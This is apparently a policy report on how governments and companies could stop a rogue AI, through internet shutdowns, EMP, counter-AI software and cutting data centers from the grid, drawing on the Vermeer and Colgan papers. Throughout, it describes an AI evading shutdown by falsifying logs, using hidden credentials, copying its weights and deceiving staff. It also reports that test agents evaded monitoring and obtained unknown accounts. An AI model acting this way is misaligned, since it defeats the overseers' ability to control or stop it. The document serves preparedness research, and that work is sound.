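When war broke out in Ethiopia's northern Tigray region on 4 November 2020, the region's roughly six million people lost phone and internet service. The government, which owned the country's only telecom company at the time, blamed sabotage by Tigrayan forces for the initial outage, but it kept most of the region disconnected for about two years. It also closed the banks and restricted deliveries of fuel, food and medicine. Phones began working again in some towns after the peace agreement of November 2022, and internet access followed in 2023.

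Aid agencies could not easily learn where people were starving, and families could not find out whether relatives were alive. The main hospital in Mekelle, the regional capital, ran short of basic medicines and could not pay its staff. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that several hundred thousand civilians died of violence, hunger and lack of medical care, though others dispute that figure. No one can say how many would have lived if the network had stayed on, because the blockade and the fighting were happening during the shutdown.

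The cut did not disable the Tigrayan forces. They retook Mekelle in June 2021 and advanced to within a few hundred kilometers of the national capital that autumn. Fighters who could use radios and messengers coped without the public network much better than civilians did.

### Russia's mobile cuts against drones

Since May 2025 Russian authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet to keep Ukrainian drones from using it for navigation or targeting. This is the closest existing case to denying a machine access to a public network. Ukrainian operators reportedly guided drones over Russian mobile networks at least once, in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby.

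By 2026 mobile internet cuts had become routine in Russia. The Moscow Times' *Mobile Internet Outages Hit St. Petersburg After Days of Disruptions in Moscow* (2026) cites a monitoring project's average of 63 affected regions a day. It also cites an estimate of 37,166 hours of outages in 2025, which must add up outages in different places, since a year has only 8,760 hours. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly tested a full cut in central Moscow that left phones able to make only emergency calls. A law now requires operators to suspend service when the Federal Security Service asks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'*.

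To make such frequent cuts bearable, the Russian government introduced a list of services that keep working during them. The list includes government websites, the central bank, large online shops and domestic social networks, but not Telegram or WhatsApp. The Ministry of Digital Development compiles it and has not published it in full, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Ruský režim zavádí "bílé seznamy", lidem neočekávaně vypadává internet*. Andrei Svintsov, a member of parliament, promised that the list would eventually cover 99 percent of services, excluding only those that people could use to control drones or carry out attacks.

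The Russian government also tries to tell people from machines. When a Russian SIM card returns from a foreign network, the operator blocks its mobile data for up to 24 hours unless the user solves a captcha (a puzzle meant to be hard for software) or phones the call center. People near the border have lost service without leaving the country because their phones picked up a foreign signal. Jacobs, in *Russia is cutting mobile data for travelers for up to 24 hours*, also reports that analysts object that most Ukrainian drones navigate by satellite or internal guidance rather than mobile data. Access Now sees the cuts largely as a way for local officials to show loyalty.

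Ukrainian attacks were continuing in September 2026, more than a year after Russia began cutting mobile data. Nobody outside the Russian military can tell how many more drones would have reached their targets without the cuts. But a drone that carries its own navigation can fly without mobile data, much as a copy of an AI can keep running on a disconnected machine. The tests that separate people from drones would work less well against an AI that can solve a captcha or hold a phone conversation. An AI that had broken into a service still allowed during a shutdown would stay connected while the public was cut off.

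During Russia's internet shutdowns, residents have bought paper maps and pagers and gone back to cash. Schoolchildren, pro-war reporters and regional governors have complained, according to The Irish Times' *'Nothing works'* (2026). More seriously, the shutdowns interfere with warnings about drone attacks. Antoniuk's *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (2026) reports that some residents received alerts only after a strike, or not at all, because the warnings came through apps and Telegram. Some regions had also chosen not to sound their sirens.

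### Estimating the cost

The most widely copied method for estimating the cost of a shutdown comes from Brookings (2016). It multiplies a country's annual output by the share that depends on digital services and by the fraction of the year the shutdown lasts. For a country with an annual output of $100 billion and a digital share of 5 percent, a complete cut of five days would cost $100 billion × 0.05 × 5/365, or about $68 million. The method then adjusts for the share of people affected and applies a multiplier for losses elsewhere in the economy. Brookings used it to estimate that 81 shutdowns between July 2015 and June 2016 cost more than $2.4 billion, according to Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*.

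The estimated cost depends heavily on the digital share and the multiplier, and economists have few measurements to check them against. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) measured the effect of one shutdown, on Sunday, 26 September 2021, when officials in the Indian state of Rajasthan cut mobile internet for 12 hours to stop cheating in a teachers' exam. The researchers counted location signals from phones near shops and businesses, and compared them with the previous three Sundays and with places just outside the affected area. Activity fell by about 35 percent in the east of the state and by more in the west, where the data were sparse. Because movement does not track economic output exactly, they scaled the eastern figure down to a 25 percent loss of output. The usual method had predicted a loss of about 16 percent.

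The researchers suggest that the usual method misses businesses that are not digital but need the internet to take payments or track deliveries. In Jaipur, the state capital, 80,000 shops reportedly closed. Phone signals did not show people making up the lost activity the next day. But the shutdown also interrupted most of those signals, so the estimate relies on phones that stored their locations and sent them later, which may not be typical. One Sunday is also weak evidence about a month-long shutdown, in which shops might adapt by taking cash, or run out of it.

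Costs also rise with dependence on the internet. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, estimated a loss of $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people in a highly connected country, compared with $0.6 million in a poorly connected one. A shutdown in a country with many AI data centers would therefore probably cost far more per person than those in Egypt or Afghanistan. None of these methods includes a monetary value for deaths, such as those of patients who could not call an ambulance.

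### The human-rights objection

In 2011, months after Egypt's cut, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression and three regional counterparts declared that cutting off whole populations from the internet could never be justified, even for national security. The UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of internet access in 2016. In 2022 the UN's human rights office was slightly less absolute, saying that shutdowns very rarely meet the legal requirements of necessity and proportionality because they affect everyone indiscriminately. A government has to show that the measure serves a legitimate aim, that nothing milder would work, and that the harm is proportionate.

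Access Now and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the internet's development, oppose shutdowns on similar grounds. They add that shutdowns block emergency information, hide abuses and weaken trust in the network. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, wants governments to consider the effects on human rights and development as well as security.

Governments usually justify shutdowns by saying the danger outweighs the loss. Indian officials cite riots and exam cheating, and the Kremlin cites drones. Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, said in 2019 that the internet was neither water nor air. In January 2020, India's Supreme Court ruled that the government may suspend the internet, but not indefinitely, and must publish its orders.

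A government could have a stronger case for a shutdown against a rogue AI than in any of these cases, if the AI was using the network to cause mass harm and narrower measures had failed. It would still need to show this, and the rapporteurs' absolute ban would allow no exception. Officials could also abuse the power to shut down the internet. InternetUA's *У Санкт-Петербурзі та Ленінградській області обмежили мобільний інтернет нібито через атаку дронів* (2026) cites the Institute for the Study of War's view that Russian authorities use the drone threat to extend their control over information. An official who wanted to silence a protest could just as easily claim that an AI was loose, which the public would find harder to check than a report of drones.

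### Speed, leaks and duration

Egypt took 20 minutes to carry out its shutdown order, but the protests had begun more than two days earlier. The government already had the legal power, only a handful of companies to call and a state-controlled exchange. Iran's government spent years building its gateway and domestic network. A country without such preparations would be slower, and any country would also need time to detect the AI and agree to act.

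The fast cuts also happened in countries that host little of the world's AI compute. China is the most likely exception, since it has many data centers and its state-owned carriers control its links abroad. It kept the Xinjiang region largely offline for ten months from July 2009. The United States has the most AI data centers of any country, and no one has tried a national cut there. Cutting off every country at once would be even harder.

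The leaks of 1 to 6 percent in Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran were in connections with the outside world. In Iran, machines inside the country could still exchange data over the domestic network. A cut like Iran's could keep an AI from spreading across the border, but copies inside the country could keep working together. To separate them, officials would have to shut down the domestic network too, including the payment and hospital systems that depend on it.

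The most complete cuts have tended to be short. Afghanistan's, which also cut off phones and banks, lasted two days. Iran could sustain its shutdown for 86 days because many essential services did not need the global internet, and Russia can repeat its cuts indefinitely because they spare the services people use most. Tigray was almost completely cut off for two years, but the government imposing the shutdown was in Addis Ababa, where phones and banks still worked.

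## Shutting down the internet or electronics worldwide

Cutting off one country's internet does not stop copies of an AI running in other countries. To stop all the copies from communicating, officials would have to shut down the internet everywhere, which no government has tried. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examines whether the United States could do it.

The paper deals only with the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and officials have concluded that a catastrophe is imminent. Vermeer examines three measures with global reach that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice: shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one. He leaves out cutting power to data centers, dividing networks into isolated parts, and trying to deter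 or persuade the AI.

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* compares measures this drastic to the Russians letting Moscow burn in 1812. But Moscow was their own city, while most of the networks that a global shutdown would disable belong to people in other countries, whose governments would have had no part in the decision.

### Withdrawing the routes

Egypt's providers disconnected the country in 2011 by withdrawing their route announcements. Vermeer considers doing the same worldwide through the Tier 1 networks, a small group of companies that own cables and routers in many countries and can reach the whole internet without paying anyone else to carry their traffic. If all of them withdrew their announcements at once, he expects nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. The smaller networks, which he estimates number about 200,000, would still have working equipment and could exchange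 traffic with their direct neighbors.

Nobody publishes an official list of Tier 1 networks, and Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the United States. If the US government could compel only the American ones, it might isolate the United States and leave the rest of the world connected. Other networks also monitor for sudden route changes, and their systems might automatically undo or filter them.

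In August 2020, a fault at CenturyLink, an American Tier 1 network, disrupted its routing for about five hours, and its routers kept advertising routes that customers had tried to withdraw. Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for many websites, measured a fall of only about 3.5 percent in global traffic. Losing every Tier 1 network would be far worse, because no other large provider would be left to take over the load.

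Even then, an AI that controlled machines in many smaller networks might pass data between them along its own routes. The plan works only if the AI can't do this quickly and on a large scale, and Vermeer doubts that this is true of a highly capable system.

People might also struggle to reverse the shutdown. In 2021 a routing error took Facebook offline for about six hours, partly because its engineers lost the internal tools they needed to fix it. After a global withdrawal, thousands of operators could be in that position at once, and they would need some other way to reach their equipment and one another.

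### Taking down the directory of names

The domain name system translates the names people use to find websites into the numerical addresses computers use to send data. At the top are 13 root servers, which direct computers to the right part of the system. Twelve organizations run them on nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers shutting down the root servers more practical than withdrawing internet routes, although all 12 organizations would have to act at almost the same time.

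The effect would be slow. Many servers keep the answers to earlier requests, and some network administrators keep a copy of the root servers' file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Some would keep working longer, because the root servers mark many of their answers as valid for two days. An AI would therefore have at least several hours to save the addresses it needed.

The AI might not need even that much time, because a program can use numerical addresses directly. Vermeer writes that the system "is a solution to a human problem". Few people know, or could use, the numerical address of their bank or their hospital's records. Disabling the system could therefore disconnect most of the public while the AI's copies kept exchanging data over working cables and routers.

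### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Networks connect to one another at more than 1,000 active internet exchange points, buildings where many companies link their equipment. Undersea cables carry over 99 percent of the traffic between continents, and more than 600 are in service or planned. Disconnecting all the exchange points and cables would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful.

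Large technology companies also have private connections to one another, and some own undersea cables. Satellites would provide further routes unless their operators joined the shutdown. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that there is "no central switch to flip". He was explaining why an AI would struggle to seize the internet, but the same variety of equipment and owners would make it hard for a government to shut it down. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a security company, called a universal switch for AI nearly impossible and likened it to shutting down the internet globally.

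If operators switch off an undersea cable's equipment on shore, they can switch it on again, but if someone cuts the cable itself, a ship has to find and repair the break. Tonga waited about five weeks for such a repair in 2022, after a volcanic eruption broke its only international cable. The world's small fleet of repair ships normally handles 150 to 200 faults a year, so repairing hundreds of cables cut in one day could take many months.

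None of these routes would remove the AI's existing copies. Technicians normally clean infected machines over the internet, by sending out updates and logging in remotely, so without it they would need another way to reach the machines.

### Slowing an AI by reducing bandwidth

A partial cut would be much easier. Vermeer estimates that disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The remaining routes could carry less data each second, which he expects would hinder the AI's spread and coordination.

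Slower connections could greatly delay an AI's spread. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, about the size of some large openly published models. Copying them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a speed that many data centers can reach. It takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, a common speed for home internet, and three months at 1 megabit per second. If only a few crowded links remained, operators could also watch them more closely than they can watch the whole internet, and a one-terabyte transfer would be hard to hide.

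Coordinating takes much less bandwidth than copying a model. A page of text takes a fraction of a second to send even at 1 megabit per second, so copies already in place could keep exchanging plans. An AI could also send a smaller and less capable model, or split the model file across many connections. Vermeer expects connections within countries to keep working after the cables between continents fail, so once one copy had crossed a slow link into a country, it could spread there at local network speed.

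A partial cut would therefore help most early on, when the AI has reached only a few regions and needs to move large files between them. It would do less against an AI that already had copies on every continent. In both cases, the public and defenders sending security updates would have to use the same slow links as the AI.

### What a day without the internet would cost

Researchers' methods for estimating the cost of national shutdowns give only a rough idea of the cost of a wider one. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day, and government statisticians have classed about a tenth of the economy as digital. By the Brookings method, before any multiplier, a day without the internet would cost the country about $8 billion. The world produces about $115 trillion a year, so the same share would put the global loss at about $32 billion a day.

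The 25 percent loss that researchers estimated for Rajasthan would cost the United States about $20 billion a day and the world $80 billion. Deloitte's 2016 figure for highly connected countries implies a US loss of only $0.8 billion a day. The two high estimates are probably closer, since Americans depend on the internet more than they did in 2016, but nobody has tested any of these estimates on a rich country that lost its whole connection.

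The daily cost would also change over time. Shops can take cash for a few days, but they may run out of goods if they can't order more. Vermeer notes that factories' control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the military all use the internet, and that the harm would depend on which of these failed and for how long. Some people would find substitutes, as Russians did with paper maps and pagers.

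Amodei warned that an AI-driven botnet could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. At $32 billion a day, a global shutdown would cost more than $220 billion in a week. Shutting down the internet for a week to prevent a loss of that size would therefore save little or no money. The shutdown would make economic sense only if the AI threatened much greater losses, or many lives. Amodei did warn that the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful.

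### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed their Windows computers. The outage grounded flights and disrupted banks, news outlets, hospitals, small businesses and government offices (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows computers.

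The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, or about 7 percent of what the United States produces in a day. Scaling this figure up by the number of computers would not give the cost of a worldwide shutdown, because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, hospitals and banks whose failures affected many other people. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe.

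CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines had to be repaired by hand. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover, canceled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million. The internet, phones and electricity kept working, so technicians could look up the fix and ask for help. After a global shutdown, technicians would have to restart their systems without knowing which suppliers were working again.

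### An electromagnetic pulse from space

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that reaches the ground over a wide area. The pulse begins with a burst that lasts less than a millionth of a second and creates high voltages in wires and antennas. Vermeer uses a peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, at which a one-centimeter antenna would pick up about 500 volts, enough to destroy small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up higher voltages. A slower part of the pulse can drive currents through power lines and damage the grid.

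The United States caused a small part of this damage in 1962, when it detonated a 1.45-megaton bomb about 400 kilometers above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox, and radiation from the explosion disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. A similar attack today could disable the satellites that people would rely on after losing their cables, along with any that the AI was using.

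A nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse generally reaches peak strength on the ground only if the weapon explodes less than 100 kilometers up. Even then, the pulse exceeds three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States this strongly would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. Covering all the world's land would take about 1,500, not far below the number of nuclear warheads the United States has deployed. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next pulse, and nobody knows how long the gaps must be.

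Vermeer thinks an electromagnetic pulse would be a viable response only if it damaged enough of the electronics the AI depends on, the United States had enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them, the pulse harmed the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive, and no other nuclear power struck back.

Buildings partly shield electronics from the pulse, which makes the damage uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and concrete and masonry also weaken it. Data centers tend to be built like that, while power lines stretch for hundreds of kilometers in the open. The pulse could therefore leave the AI's computers intact while cutting off the public's electricity. Experts disagree about how badly a pulse would damage the grid. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the electricity industry, concluded in 2019 that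 a single detonation could black out several states but would probably damage few large transformers. A congressional commission warned in 2004 of much longer-lasting damage. Vermeer thinks nobody could determine the real effect on electronics without setting off a pulse.

Officials would need fewer weapons if they knew where the AI was running, since a few detonations could reach a country's data centers. But Vermeer points out that they could then cut the electricity to those sites or that region instead, with less damage and less risk of war. Officials would be most tempted to use a pulse when the AI could be anywhere, which is also when they would need the most weapons.

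A worldwide shutdown could do more harm to people than to the AI. Defenders would lose the computers and communications they needed to keep fighting, and an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover before they did.

Other governments would see American nuclear missiles exploding over or near their territory and would have only minutes to decide whether this was the start of an attack. Vermeer thinks the United States would have to convince them of its intentions. That would take time and cooperation, but he had considered the pulse largely because a single country could carry it out quickly. He concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

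### Releasing AI programs to fight the rogue one

The third option in Vermeer's paper is to use software against the rogue AI, which would not require people to shut down their own infrastructure. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI would remove the rogue AI. He thinks tools like these are more likely to work than a shutdown or a pulse, but nobody has built them for this purpose, and they too could escape control.

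The hunting program would have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI might have to rely on hacked machines. But the program needs a working internet to spread, so releasing it conflicts with a shutdown. Vermeer suggests using such tools first and shutting down the internet afterward, to limit the spread of whatever they missed.

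Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper's conclusions. He was even more skeptical than Vermeer about using AI to keep AI in check.

### What Vermeer concludes and what he leaves out

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably cannot deal reliably with a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore of the highest importance. He told Vox that AI is unlikely to cause extinction, but that loss of control is likely enough to prepare for. He said "We have only bad options left to us" about an AI that is already hostile and has spread around the world.

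The first conclusion is well supported for the case he chose. The figures for exchange points, cables and warheads all support it, and an AI capable of causing a worldwide emergency would probably be good at finding other paths. But he had already excluded the narrower measures that might work against a less widespread AI, such as the one in the data-center scenario by Colgan and colleagues. They warn that even in that scenario, officials cutting the data center's network connections would have to reach many private companies, and a single missed path could make the cut fail. This would still be far easier than disconnecting the world.

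Vermeer also leaves out measures that countries would have to prepare in advance. He does mention one, which is to rebuild the internet's physical infrastructure so that operators could disconnect it quickly. They might then act in minutes, but hackers, governments and the AI itself would all have a reason to seize or disable the mechanism. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, wants people to invest now in infrastructure that gives an AI less to attack, in case they can never regain control.

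If governments agreed on a plan in advance, the United States would not need to compel foreign companies, and other nuclear powers would be less likely to mistake its actions for an attack. RAND has run four exercises in which players acting as the U.S. president's senior security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

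Governments could agree to a shutdown and still miss hidden copies of the AI. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on an online forum, describes a role-playing exercise in Washington in which the players shut down AI servers internationally after an obvious warning. The shutdown took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players judged that they had lost. This result depends on the game's assumptions, including how capable the AI was and how well it could run on a few machines, so it is weak evidence about a real system.

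John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that an AI would need enormous computing power to take over the internet on a large scale, that advanced chips are scarce, and that an AI would need human help to get many more of them. If he is right, a dangerous AI could do serious damage in fewer places, and officials might gain more by finding and disconnecting those places than by trying to shut down the whole internet.

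## Cutting off data centers and their chips

A targeted cut would stop the computers at one or a few sites and leave the rest of the country connected. In October 2026 Colgan and colleagues examined whether American officials could do this by disconnecting a data center from the grid. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and legally, and that backup power might keep the computers running even after the grid connection was cut.

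### Six measures and how each can fail

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a rogue AI as a six-rung ladder. Cutting electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Measure | Who takes it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI's activity | The developer, or the firm running the model | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
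| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | It has logins or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
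| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, the building's operator | Many private companies must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses compute abroad |

Some of these weaknesses have already appeared. Colgan and colleagues see signs that AI agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and agents have obtained and used accounts that their operators did not know about. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response system and set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automation could speed up a developer's response on its own machines,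 but it would not shut down a copy running on someone else's.

In the Brown scenario, the first three measures fail because the firm running the AI sees falsified logs, nobody has a full list of the AI's logins, and the developer can't control the running copy. The AI also adapts faster than the people trying to remove it.

Colgan and colleagues chose a case of moderate danger because the law matters most there. With a weaker system, the developer or the firm could probably regain control. In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In a moderate case, a utility's lawyers would want to know who had authorized the cut, and getting an answer could take days.

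Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail even in this case, including the difficulty of physically locating the AI, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They regard cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to stop the AI is to ask a court to order them to.

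Finding the AI is harder than finding the machine that attacked a victim. Investigators can often trace an attack to an internet address and ask the hosting company which customer was using it. But the AI may have sent its traffic through a hacked computer elsewhere, and the program carrying out the attack may run in a different building from the model. Barnett and colleagues list tracking down the hardware as one of the tasks of an emergency shutdown, and they describe an AI running in a few easily located data centers as the optimistic case.

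*The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. None of them stops everything. If the model stops producing text, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If someone blocks one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power stops only the machines at that site, and it may destroy the logs investigators need to work out what the AI did.

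### What happens when a data center loses the grid

Data centers protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which switch to stored energy almost instantly when the voltage drops. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid, describes the usual designs in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites have large battery-backed units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, while others put units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks beside the servers. Another design uses a spinning flywheel to keep a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

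The batteries only have to last until the generators start, which usually takes less than a minute. After that, the site can run as long as it has fuel. Operators commonly store enough diesel for one to three days and arrange deliveries for longer outages. A large generator burns roughly 70 gallons an hour for each megawatt it produces, so a 100-megawatt site would need about 7,000 gallons an hour. Over two days it would use about 340,000 gallons, or 37 loads of a 9,000-gallon tanker truck.

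Police could stop diesel deliveries to a data center that had been cut off from the grid, so its generators would run out of fuel within a few days. How long they lasted would depend partly on the people inside. When Hurricane Sandy flooded the fuel pumps of a building in Lower Manhattan in 2012, employees and customers of a hosting company kept its generator running by carrying buckets of diesel up 17 flights of stairs. An AI without robots would need people to do such work for it, either willingly or because it had deceived them.

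Data centers in Virginia have switched smoothly to backup power several times. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, causing six brief faults within 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Data centers using about 1,500 megawatts left the grid. There were 60 of them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

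Most of that load disconnected at the third voltage dip. Many data centers have controls that count voltage disturbances and typically switch the site to backup power after three in one minute, then keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts did not return for hours.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, again after a fault on a Virginia line. In about a minute, demand on the grid run by PJM, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. PJM reports that 2,970 megawatts of data centers dropped off the grid first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts to drop off. These add up to slightly more than PJM's total of about 3,800 megawatts, probably because the figures are preliminary. PJM also counts a loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025, though NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according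 to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events as evidence that backup power could defeat a grid cut. The evidence is good for the first hours, since dozens of large sites switched to backup power automatically. It is weaker for a cut lasting days, because NERC found that the data centers' own equipment had disconnected them in 2024, so staff could reconnect to the grid when they were ready, and nobody was blocking their fuel.

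The events also show how a targeted cut could affect other customers. When a large user suddenly stops drawing power, power plants briefly produce more than everyone else is using, and frequency and voltage rise. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) told a PJM committee that operators quickly reduced generation and the imbalance was back within limits in nine minutes. A utility disconnecting several large sites on purpose could avoid most of this by warning the grid operator and reducing the sites' supply in steps, but that would take longer, and the AI might notice.

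### Sites with their own power plants, and sites without backup

Some new AI campuses generate electricity on site with gas turbines, often because the local utility cannot supply enough power in time. Disconnecting such a campus from the grid may have no effect on its computers. Officials would have to ask another company, with its own contracts and legal duties, to close a gas pipeline valve. But a site that relies on piped gas rarely stores much of it, so its turbines could stop sooner than diesel generators with full tanks.

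Officials may not know how much spare generation a campus has, which would make it hard to predict what an emergency cut would do. *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis written mainly for investors, compares permits and announcements with public records of the equipment. At SpaceX's Colossus site, the on-site power comes from a temporary rental fleet, and those records aren't enough to work out its spare capacity.

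Large training sites can run with less backup power than ordinary data centers. During training, operators regularly save the model's unfinished weights, so after a power failure they can resume from the last saved copy and lose only the work done since. Banks and hospitals that use data centers cannot accept such an interruption. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the grid supply at its new AI site in Atlanta was reliable enough to leave out on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the AI chips. Cutting the site's grid power would stop those chips immediately, whether or not the staff agreed.

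Few companies publish such details, so outsiders cannot tell how common this arrangement is. But it means the largest sites, which draw the most public attention, may be among the easiest to stop. A smaller commercial data center like the one in the Brown scenario is more likely to have full backup, because its tenants pay for it.

A utility can arrange in advance to reduce a data center's power. OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, is expected to need about 3,200 megawatts, and Georgia Power would be able to reduce the supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). OpenAI intends to seek similar agreements for its future American campuses that specify how much each can reduce its use, how quickly and for how long.

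An agreement like this gives the utility a tested procedure and someone to call. It would not stop a rogue AI by itself, since more than two thirds of the supply would continue and the operator would choose which computers to turn off. OpenAI's campuses could also keep computers running on batteries or their own generators during a reduction, because the utility only wants them to draw less from the grid.

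### Who can order a large customer off the grid

American utilities can disconnect a customer who does not pay or whose equipment is dangerous. They can also shed load, which means disconnecting some customers when there is too little electricity for everyone. None of these grounds would apply to a rogue AI if the bills for its machines were paid, the wiring was safe, and electricity was plentiful. The energy secretary can order power plants and utilities to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency, but Congress created that authority to keep electricity flowing.

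Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports the Brown paper's finding that grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for software in one building harming people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the AI could have copied itself elsewhere by then. Bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act address who may order a system stopped, but Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals neglect how anyone would carry out the order.

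Texas has gone furthest in arranging to disconnect large customers. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 on 20 June 2025, when companies were asking to connect data centers to the state's grid faster than anyone could build power plants to supply them. By October, requests to connect large loads had reached 205 gigawatts, up from 56 a year earlier, and data centers accounted for 70 percent, according to Sidley's *How New Law Transforms Large Load Power Projects in Texas* (2025).

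Besides the supply itself, legislators worried that other customers might have to pay for lines built to serve data centers that never opened. They also worried because the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had no way to make large users reduce their demand in an emergency, as McGuireWoods' *Texas Senate Bill 6 Significantly Expands Regulatory Oversight Over Large Loads* explains. Some data centers wanted to buy the output of an existing power plant next door, which would take that electricity away from everyone else. Tsveklova and Jamison (2025), in *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers*, expect the law to change the cost, design and timing of such projects.

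The law gives ERCOT and the utilities several tools:

- During load shedding, large non-critical customers must accept cuts, according to Utility Dive. Before a new site of 75 megawatts or more connects, the utility must make sure it has the equipment to cut the supply.
- In a power emergency, ERCOT can have large sites with substantial backup either use their generators or reduce their demand, after reasonable notice.
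- Under a voluntary program, sites of 75 megawatts or more can accept payment to reduce demand or change to backup power when a shortage is coming, with at least a day's notice.

Texas is building much of what a fast cut would require, since load shedding can happen within minutes of an order. But ERCOT can use it only when electricity is short. To use it against an AI, the state would have to add a new reason for cutting supply and decide who could invoke it. It would also have to change the rules on backup power, because a data center that switches to its own generators relieves the grid but keeps running the AI.

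The exemption for critical customers could cause another dispute, because a commercial data center may store a hospital's records alongside the machines running the AI. Regulators left many such details to later rules. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the state's utility commission and ERCOT still working out how to apply the law.

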